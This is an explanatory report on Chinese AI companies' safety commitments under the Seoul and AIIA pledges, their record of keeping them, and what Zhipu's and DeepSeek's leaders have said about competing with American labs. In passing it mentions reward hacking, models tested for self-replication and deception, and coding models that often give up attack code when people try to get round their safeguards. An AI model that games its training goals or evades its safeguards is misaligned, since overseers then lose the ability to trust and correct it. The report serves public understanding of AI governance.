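# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and their leaders' statements on competition with American labs

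## Zhipu AI and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Baidu are Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019, according to the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026). It now calls itself Z.ai, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares. DeepSeek, a start-up led by Liang Wenfeng, was little known abroad until January 2025, when it released one of the world's strongest models for anyone to download. Baidu, led by chief executive Robin Li, runs China's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie models.

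AI companies have made several voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, treats these promises as a minimum standard for company behaviour, not a replacement for regulation. He also argues that they are much less useful if China does not take part. The commitments cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, and China is one of the two countries that matter most for building it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI now both endorse the option of pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

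### What the signatories promised

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that had agreed to them. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that robust safety measures were imperative as the company went deeper into AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

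AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents includes the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. In the preamble, the companies promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's plan for measuring severe risks from its models and for acting when those risks grow too large. The promise to publish one is the only commitment with a deadline and the easiest to check. Most of the numbered paragraphs describe what the framework should contain.

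Under paragraph I, companies commit to assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Under paragraph II, they set risk thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They explain how they chose each threshold, give examples of situations that would cross it, and monitor how close a model is to crossing it. Paragraph III covers mitigations, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy) from theft.

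Under Paragraph IV, the most demanding of the commitments, companies agree to set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a risk threshold, and to continue only if they judge that the remaining risk will stay below it. If no mitigation is enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company is halfway through training a model, and early tests suggest that it could walk a novice through making a biological weapon. To keep the promise, the company needs a threshold written down beforehand, a test good enough to catch the problem during training, and somebody with the authority to stop the run. It also has to write off the money already spent on compute, the time on specialised chips that makes up much of the cost of a model. The clause has no exception for competition, so the company must do this even if a rival is a month from finishing an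 equivalent model. A company that releases open weights, as Zhipu does, has to decide before release, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

A weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges the results. A company with a vague enough threshold could sign the commitments without ever triggering paragraph IV.

Under the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier ones (V), assign roles and resources (VI), and report publicly on implementation (VII), except where disclosure would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share withheld information with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also promise to explain what role outsiders play in checking them (VIII). The preamble lists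 current good practices, including red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. The text provides for no inspectors or sanctions. In the same press release, Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

The commitments cover only frontier AI. This matters for Zhipu in particular, because a company whose models trail the leaders can argue that most of its duties do not apply yet.

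### Who signed

Other Chinese companies also had the opportunity to sign. Singer writes that the drafters approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they saw how much depended on the world's second AI power. He warns against reading the companies' absence as lack of interest, but he doesn't report why any of them declined, so any explanation is inference.

According to Singer, Chinese authorities like to launch a domestic version of an idea before they join the foreign one. They announced their Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before China signed the UK-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Something similar happened after Seoul, when seventeen Chinese firms, including Zhipu, signed the domestic AIIA commitments in December 2024. These resemble the Seoul text but put much less emphasis on red lines. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government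 wanted to show that it was embracing AI. If so, the firms that declined to sign the Seoul text in May 2024 may have been avoiding its paragraphs II and IV. Zhipu doesn't fit this theory well, because it signed despite its Tsinghua roots and many state customers.

More companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The change log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added organisations that day but does not name them. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, and two American companies, Nvidia and Magic. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were not on the list.

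### Zhipu's record

Zhipu missed the Paris deadline and still had not published a safety framework sixteen months later. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Two months later, the nonprofit evaluator METR listed every published framework that it knew of, and none was from Zhipu. The best evidence comes from Zhipu itself, which chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, surveyed companies for its 2026 index.

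A year earlier, in the July 2025 survey by Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu had instead chosen the option for companies that had published a framework and were implementing it. Whoever answered may have been thinking of an internal document or the company's filings with Chinese regulators. The 2026 answer, unlike the earlier one, fits what Elmgren and colleagues and METR found between the two surveys.

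Some of Zhipu's other answers in 2025 compare well with those of its American rivals. It reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI and xAI reported no such policy. Zhipu also said that before release it had trained its model on dangerous tasks in areas including biology, chemistry and cyber-offence, to find out how harmful the model could become. This test is important for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can do the same training. Neither xAI nor OpenAI had run it. OpenAI explained that it tests versions of its models without refusals and does not release the weights of the models concerned.

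These descriptions come from Zhipu itself. The company may well have written thresholds, since a policy of reporting breaches presupposes them. Paragraph VII was supposed to make them public, but nobody outside the company can say how close any of its models has come to one. Zhipu has also kept its plan for controlling AGI private. Its stated reason in 2025 was that its models had not reached that level, and in 2026 that the field was moving fast and much about the solutions was still uncertain.

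The index gives Zhipu a D-, down from a D in December 2025. A panel of seven outside experts failed it on risk assessment, governance and existential safety, meaning its plans for AI that could threaten humanity. It got a D- for safety frameworks and its best mark, a C-, for current harms. The reviewers found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. But the reviewers attributed Zhipu's rating more to Chinese regulation than to the company's own initiative, and they described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

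The Future of Life Institute is itself an advocacy group, and one of its indicators is whether company leaders endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe, and strong public support. This indicator favours Zhipu, because Zhang Peng signed and no one in the corporate leadership of the other eight companies did.

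### How the Western signatories compare

The nonprofit METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories in its December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They are sorted by home country below.

| Home country | Signatories | With a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
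| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |

IBM and Inflection AI are the American signatories without a published safety framework, and Mistral is the French one. American companies have kept the promise to publish a framework by the deadline far better than Chinese companies have, though three Chinese signatories are a small sample.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. So by the end of 2025, only eight of the twenty signatories had published anything that matched the promise not to develop. Four of those eight were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they publicly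 explain why, but a condition about competitors seems inconsistent with paragraph IV, which contains no such condition.

Publishing a safety framework is also a limited indicator of a company's overall safety. xAI has a framework and Zhipu has none, but the index panel gave xAI the lower overall grade, an F. On safety frameworks alone, xAI got a D, barely better than Zhipu's D-.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

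Zhipu acted more carefully in August 2026 than its safety documents would suggest. CAISI (2026) judged that the company's previous model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. Popa (2026) reported that in July Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, was arguing that security in AI comes from openness and not from barriers. Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese open models. A month later Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks so that vetted security partners could test it first.

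Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's open weights because of the model's skill at hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model scored 84.5 percent in Zhipu's own tests on CyberGym, which measures the ability to find vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored slightly lower, at 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which measures attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, more than double its predecessor's score but far below Mythos 5's 78.0 percent. Zhipu had not intended this jump. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who said that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

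This is evidence that Zhipu will give something up for safety, but it gave up little. Customers could use the model through Zhipu's paid services from the day of launch, and before the tests were over, the company announced roughly when it would release the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no end date. Zhipu has no public threshold, so no one outside the company knows what test result would have led it to withhold the weights permanently, which is the case paragraph IV addresses.

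### Tang Jie on the gap with American labs

Seven months before that launch, Tang had described both Zhipu and China as still falling behind. On 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, the company and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has an abridged English transcript. Tang told the audience that some people looked at the latest Chinese open releases and concluded that China had overtaken America. He thought instead that "our gap might still be widening", because American companies keep most of their large models closed. A ranking of open models leaves out most of the American competition, so a Chinese lead in it is weak evidence about the frontier. He said bluntly that his colleagues took comfort from such rankings: "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good".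 He granted that China might be doing well in some areas, and he gave no figures.

If Tang was right, Zhipu could argue under the Seoul text that its models were not frontier AI, so the duties to assess them and set thresholds did not yet apply. It had already used similar reasoning about its AGI plan. The argument would not excuse the missing framework, which Zhipu had promised by a fixed date regardless of how its models ranked. It also became much harder to make once GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding vulnerabilities.

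Tang planned to keep scaling in 2026, to work on new model architectures, and to give models lasting memory and the ability to keep learning, which together might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans". He did not treat the gap as a reason to slow down or as room to be cautious. He does not mention thresholds or stopping in the transcript, but ChinaTalk cut the discussion to about half its length, so the omission is weak evidence. Yang Zhilin, who runs the rival developer Moonshot AI, did address stopping at the same event, saying that fear must not halt progress. Tang also said that computers might reach superintelligence by combining their advantages in storage, programming and search. He said this less than three months after the publication of the statement against building superintelligence that bears Zhang Peng's name.

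## The AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, or AIIA commitments. They were the strongest collective position on AI safety Chinese industry had taken so far, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The AIIA is China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat and announced the commitments.

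The commitments have no legal force, but Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives them weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities and AIIA promises have become law before. In 2019 and 2020, CAICT officials led AIIA working groups that issued recommendations and wrote an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge. Regulators later used those recommendations as the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in December 2024 could reasonably expect some of the clauses to become legal requirements.

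In spring 2026 it was still unclear whether or when China would pass a general AI law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, though the country's main AI standards body had just set up a working group on AI safety.

State backing also makes a signature harder to interpret. A company that joins a pledge run by its country's industry ministry may be worried about AI risks, or it may want to stay on good terms with the government. Zhipu's signature on the foreign-led Seoul text is better evidence of what the company itself wanted.

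### The six commitments and the seventeen companies

The full text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has a short preamble and six numbered commitments.

Under Commitment I, companies name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. They also set "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate precautions when they release models openly. Under Commitment II, they red-team each model before releasing or updating it. For large models, they focus this testing on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

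Commitments III and IV mostly cover ordinary information security. Companies promise to catch data poisoning (tampering with training data to corrupt a model), encrypt user data, run regular penetration tests and prepare for security incidents. Under Commitment V, they promise to disclose their safety measures and tell the public about each model's abilities, limits and risks. Commitment VI covers research into newer applications, such as AI agents and robots. Companies agree to assess the risks of these applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements", and share their findings with the public.

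AGORA's English copy of the text translates several company names literally, which makes some of the best-known signatories hard to recognize. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Xiyu" is MiniMax and "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI. Volcano Engine, another signatory, is ByteDance's cloud business. The other large technology companies on the list are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant Group. Zhipu, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and the security company 360 also signed, as did China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. All three Chinese companies that have signed the Seoul commitments are also on the domestic list.

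Moonshot AI, StepFun and Baichuan, three start-ups that build large language models, are not among the signatories. Moonshot is the most important of the three. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, added to the American debate over Chinese open-weight models.

### What the Seoul text has and the Chinese text lacks

Singer concluded from shared language in the two texts that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. The table compares the two sets of commitments on six points.

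| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Before every release or update | Internal and external, for frontier models |
| Transparency | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | Public reporting, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |
| Data and infrastructure security | Two full commitments | Cybersecurity and protection against insiders, mainly for unreleased weights |
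| Open-source safeguards | "Appropriate" measures | No specific clause |
| Thresholds | "Realistic" baselines, left undefined | Levels of intolerable risk, with examples |
| Promise to stop | None | No development or deployment if safeguards are not enough |

The Chinese text is broader because it covers all of a company's models, not only frontier AI. It also has a line on open releases, which matters because China's strongest models are often free to download. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Seoul signatories committed to red-teaming by outsiders as well as their own staff, while AIIA signatories promise only to use experts, who may be their own employees.

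The last two rows of the table matter most for whether a company would slow down. A "baseline" could work like a risk threshold if a company wrote it that way. But the Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", which gives companies wide discretion, and they do not promise to publish their baselines or to take any particular action when a model falls short. Under the AIIA commitments, the company in the earlier example, whose half-trained model could help a novice make a biological weapon, would have to identify the risk and have a process for responding to it, but could still finish the training run.

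Singer argues that the red lines are missing because they looked too restrictive, given that China wants AI to raise growth and that its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had lasting effects. The ministry's priorities since then fit this explanation. At the alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026, a ministry official called manufacturing the main battlefield for applying AI, according to GMT8 Press' *The 16th plenary meeting of the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026).

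But Chinese institutions close to the government have used red lines elsewhere. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework, written with Concordia AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the framework's red lines for cyber-offence, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and other dangers. When CAICT asked signatories how they were carrying out the commitments, it pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both set risk thresholds. So officials seem comfortable with red lines in research papers and even as examples for companies. This evidence is still consistent with a narrower version of Singer's explanation, that officials did not want to ask companies to promise to stop at a red line.

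CAICT may also have thought the worst risks were too distant to justify such a promise. In a November 2025 report, it rated loss of control over advanced AI a "medium-low priority" because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the report and an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou wants the central government to have explicit legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks. His proposal suggests that neither the law nor the industry pledge now provides a clear way to halt a dangerous training run.

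### What Chinese companies mean by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials have often used it to mean social stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville, uses this ambiguity to challenge Singer's view that Chinese and Western developers are converging. Colville points to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. Ten of the seventeen AIIA signatories contributed to these standards. Companies must meet the regulator's standards before they can legally launch a model to the public.

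For red-teaming, the standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions cover 31 risks. The first listed are violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity and social stability. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body involved in drafting the standards, checks whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

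Colville also ran his own test, asking three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

This is good evidence about what Chinese companies must test for by law, and a company short of staff and compute will presumably run the mandatory tests first. It is weaker evidence about the AIIA commitments. Commitment II mentions reasoning, decision-making and uses such as healthcare, but not political content. Its wording is loose enough that a company could satisfy it with a set of political questions, a serious test of hacking ability, or both. Readers can therefore learn little from a promise to red-team until the company publishes what it tested.

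### The July 2025 revision

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented an updated text on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), was published in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT, that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad and that it showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models.

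The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth is now stronger on misuse, with companies promising to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. The text does not name those fields, but Yu did at the same session, when he warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The revision also removed the references to agents and robots, along with the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the original text came to mentioning loss of control.

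The seventh commitment is new. Companies promise to take part in international discussions of AI safety, exchange experience in assessing and reducing risks, and help with public education and training. Neither change added a threshold or a promise to stop.

Concordia AI found five new signatories on a website that CAICT and the AIIA launched around the same time: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of large language models, so their signing brought little more frontier development under the pledge.

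Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek stayed out of this round. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that it was conspicuously absent. A commenter on their article disputed this, arguing that the new text was only a follow-up work plan and that there was nothing for companies to sign. The commenter added that DeepSeek had disclosed in July 2025 how it was carrying out the original promises.

CAICT's announcement mostly supports what the reader said about signing. "Work plan" is a poor description of seven full commitments, but CAICT launched them in the name of CnAISDA's members, which are not companies, and listed no corporate signatories. CAICT also promised to work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing, which suggests that it was relying on the signatures it already had. Concordia AI likewise described the five newcomers as joining the original seventeen, which included DeepSeek.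 DeepSeek most likely neither withdrew nor refused to sign. The comment is the only source for the claim that DeepSeek disclosed its practices.

### How the companies have carried out the promises

CAICT asked signatories to send it details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. This follow-up was a good sign, since the AIIA text has no deadlines. The public results were 43 brief summaries of common practices on the new website. Concordia AI judged them relatively generic and found little detail on what individual companies were doing. An outsider could not use them to check, for example, whether Baidu had red-teamed its latest model.

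At least one company seems to have done more testing than it has published. *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'*, a South China Morning Post story by Chow, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication (the ability to copy themselves) and cyber-offence. Chow relied on one anonymous source, who did not specify when the tests took place or which models they covered, and DeepSeek did not respond to his questions. If the source was right, DeepSeek tested for risks well outside the regulator's content rules but kept the results private, which seems inconsistent with its promise to inform the public about risks.

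CAICT's own tests provide more detailed evidence. In November 2025 it published security assessments of fifteen open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all signatories. It rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk and the other four low-risk or controllable. Non-experts who asked the models for attack code got functional code in 32.7 percent of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. These figures are fairly credible because CAICT helps run the pledge and has little reason to make its signatories look bad. Some of the models may be older than the pledge, but the results still suggest that the "appropriate" measures for open releases were often weak.

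In February 2026, CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list. Earlier the same month, thirteen companies signed a separate set of commitments, led by the AIIA, on the safety of AI agents, a subject the July revision had dropped.

Alibaba and DeepSeek, like Zhipu, had published no safety framework by the time of the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The AIIA commitments don't require one, so this isn't a breach. But the companies also got poor grades for things they had promised to do. All three got an F for risk assessment. For information sharing, Zhipu and Alibaba got a D and DeepSeek a D-. The index credited Alibaba, though, with dividing safety work between its Qwen model team and its company-wide security team, roughly the structure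 Commitment I describes.

In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an AI system games its training goals instead of doing the task. It also covered steps to curb cyber-offence by Kimi, the model family from Moonshot, which was not on the 2024 list of signatories. Signing the pledge may not distinguish the companies that do safety work from those that don't.

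### The industry's reply to its critics

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders responded to foreign criticism of their safety record. They argued in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* that Chinese companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and that people should not judge them through a Western lens.

They have a point about the evidence. Western evaluators rely heavily on published documents and survey answers, so a company that tests its models privately and reports to its regulator will score badly. DeepSeek and Alibaba skipped the Future of Life Institute's survey, so its panel could not credit them for work it knew nothing about. But the AIIA commitments were written by a Chinese body, and in them the companies promised to disclose their safety measures proactively. By that standard, the 43 generic summaries still disclose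 little.

According to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*, former DeepSeek researcher Tu Jinhao said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety work and that most compute went into training.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortage but a different cause. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference in July, found that leading Chinese labs generally treated safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Several people told him that US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, made this worse by leaving labs with less compute for testing. The argument is plausible, but the people making it would benefit from looser controls, and if Tu is right about how companies divide their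 compute, much of any extra compute would go into training.

Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, was more optimistic. He saw Chinese laboratories, universities and standards bodies developing into a serious network for evaluating frontier models, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable member. Yet he found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally require companies to provide access to their proprietary models before release. Unless a company volunteers its model, the laboratory may have to wait until the model's release to evaluate it.

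## Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek on the gap with American labs

DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public, and the fullest record of his views on the American lead consists of two interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves and an investor-meeting transcript that leaked in July 2026. In 2024 he blamed China's lag mainly on a habit of imitation, but by 2026 he blamed a shortage of chips.

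### The Waves interviews

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In 2021 it built a supercomputer with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a year before US export controls first covered them. Yu Lili interviewed him for Waves in May 2023, when he had just set up DeepSeek (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). He told her that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI out of curiosity. He also planned to publish most of its results, so that even a small app could use large models cheaply and a few companies would not monopolise the technology. He did not yet estimate the size of the American lead.

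Liang discussed the gap with American labs in a second Waves interview in July 2024, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*. DeepSeek had recently released its V2 model at about one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. V2's new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, needed only 5 to 13 percent of the memory of the usual design. Liang called this quite ordinary by American standards. He thought it had surprised Silicon Valley because the innovation came from a Chinese company, and most Chinese companies were used to following.

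Liang said that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", rather than the one or two years by which people often said China was behind. A company that copies can catch up with one generation of models but still have to wait for someone else to invent the next. He thought China lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people to innovate, but he did not think it was short of capital.

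In the same interview he estimated that China's best labs needed about four times as much compute as the world's best for the same result. He said that weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute required, and that Chinese labs also learned less from their data, so they needed twice as much of it, which doubled the compute again. He gave no measurements for either factor, and multiplying them assumes that they don't overlap. They may well overlap, since a better design can also get more out of the same data.

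Liang defended open source partly on commercial grounds. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes fast, and that even OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's team as its lasting advantage, and said that publishing attracted good researchers because they enjoyed seeing others build on their work. He promised that DeepSeek would not become closed source.

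### The leaked investor meeting

Liang spoke to investors on 20 May 2026 in a closed online meeting that lasted about four hours, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. DeepSeek was then raising outside money for the first time. Two months later, a purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet.

DeepSeek has not confirmed that the online reports of Liang's comments are genuine. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified them either. But their sources said that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round partly because the reports frustrated Liang. This suggests that the substance of the comments is real, though a forgery could have frustrated him too.

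The exact wording is less reliable because the Chinese text looks like raw output from speech-recognition software, with unfinished sentences and names that make no sense. In one answer about coding agents, Liang calls "Office" a fairly certain target and "MIS" only a goal. Momentum Works, which translated part of the discussion, took "MIS" to mean DeepSeek's own training software. He more likely said Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic model lines. If so, he was confident of matching Opus but unsure about Mythos, the stronger of the two.

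The figures for China's lag are equally inconsistent. In one passage of the full text, Liang puts it at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and two years, before settling on one to two years. Zhang's article for the news outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, gives the lag as 12 to 18 months. Momentum Works left the passage out.

Liang says DeepSeek uses about one-twentieth of American labs' compute to do what they did one to two years earlier. He wants to cut the lag to six months or even three. He thinks it is unrealistic for DeepSeek to overtake the American labs across the board while they have more than ten times its compute, but that it could lead in a few chosen areas.

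### Compute and export controls

In 2026 Liang attributed every difference between American and Chinese AI, including the difference in talent, to compute. He reasoned that researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and so learn less. In the minutes that Zhang saw, he put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters (those used to process any given piece of text), compared with tens of billions for China's best. American labs don't publish such numbers, so the 800 billion figure is his estimate.

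Liang thought that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's latest, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. ChinaTalk cited a much higher estimate from before the leak, the chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the same generation. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Patel was counting chips that belong to High-Flyer.

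Some of Liang's other answers also contradict the idea that compute explains the whole gap. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, he said the gap lay mainly in high-quality labelled data. According to Momentum Works' translation, he said the bottleneck there was time, rather than money or chips, because American companies had started earlier. About half of his core researchers were labelling data. He also had a reason to describe the gap as one that chips could close, because he was speaking to people whose money would buy them.

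Liang attributes the shortage to both export controls and lower Chinese investment. For DeepSeek itself, the controls seem to matter more. In 2024 he told Waves that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were. In the 2026 transcript, he says he would happily spend all the new funding on Nvidia chips within six months, but doubts he can find enough at a reasonable price. He says that spending even 20 billion yuan that year would be a triumph for his purchasing department.

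DeepSeek has since raised far more than that. IT Home's *DeepSeek Closes New Round on the 100-Billion-Yuan Scale, Liang Wenfeng Keeps Absolute Control* (2026) put the second funding round, completed in November, at 100 to 105.5 billion yuan, on top of about 51 billion in June. Liang still holds about 67 percent of the company, directly and indirectly, so he would largely decide whether to slow down or speed up.

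The export controls don't cut DeepSeek off from chips completely. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, which Liang considered equal to only about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he said larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably meaning chips covered by the export controls. He was buying from Huawei mainly to help build a domestic alternative.

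He also thinks the controls are making this alternative possible. Few Chinese companies would bother to switch if they could buy Nvidia's chips normally, but now they all have to. Liang expected the software problems with Chinese chips to be solved within a year and production to remain the bottleneck through 2028. By his account, the controls hold DeepSeek back now and will weaken Nvidia's position in China later. The first effect is easier to believe because DeepSeek is already experiencing it, while the second depends on how fast Huawei can expand production.

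### Self-improving models, and the absence of safety

Liang organises his whole company around reaching AGI, whereas Robin Li of Baidu has doubted that it is close. Liang's next milestone is continual learning, meaning a model that keeps learning on the job as a new employee does. He admits that nobody has found a method that works. After continual learning, he expects models that can do their own research and develop their successors, followed by capable robots.

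Liang told investors that DeepSeek's first goal was to make its models useful to the company itself, so that each version would speed up work on the next. He called this the fastest route to AGI. In Momentum Works' version of his remarks, he expects no single critical point but thinks progress may become non-linear as AI accelerates AI research. Many safety researchers are particularly worried about this feedback loop because it could leave people little time to notice and correct a problem.

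Liang doesn't mention safety, regulation or slowing down anywhere in the full Chinese text, and none of the investors asks him about them. ChinaTalk also found that the dangers of AGI never came up. Liang describes the company's biggest risk as staff leaving. He treats hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but that isn't a priority. He imagines progress stopping only as a commercial worst case, in which DeepSeek would support itself by selling access to its existing models.

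Liang often talks about restraint, by which he means open models and low prices, according to *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026). DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months, and Liang argues that a company that tries to take too much of AI's profits will lose to one that takes less. He expects to release even his strongest models openly because he sees no advantage in keeping them closed. His reasoning doesn't include the risk of misuse, which led Zhipu to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

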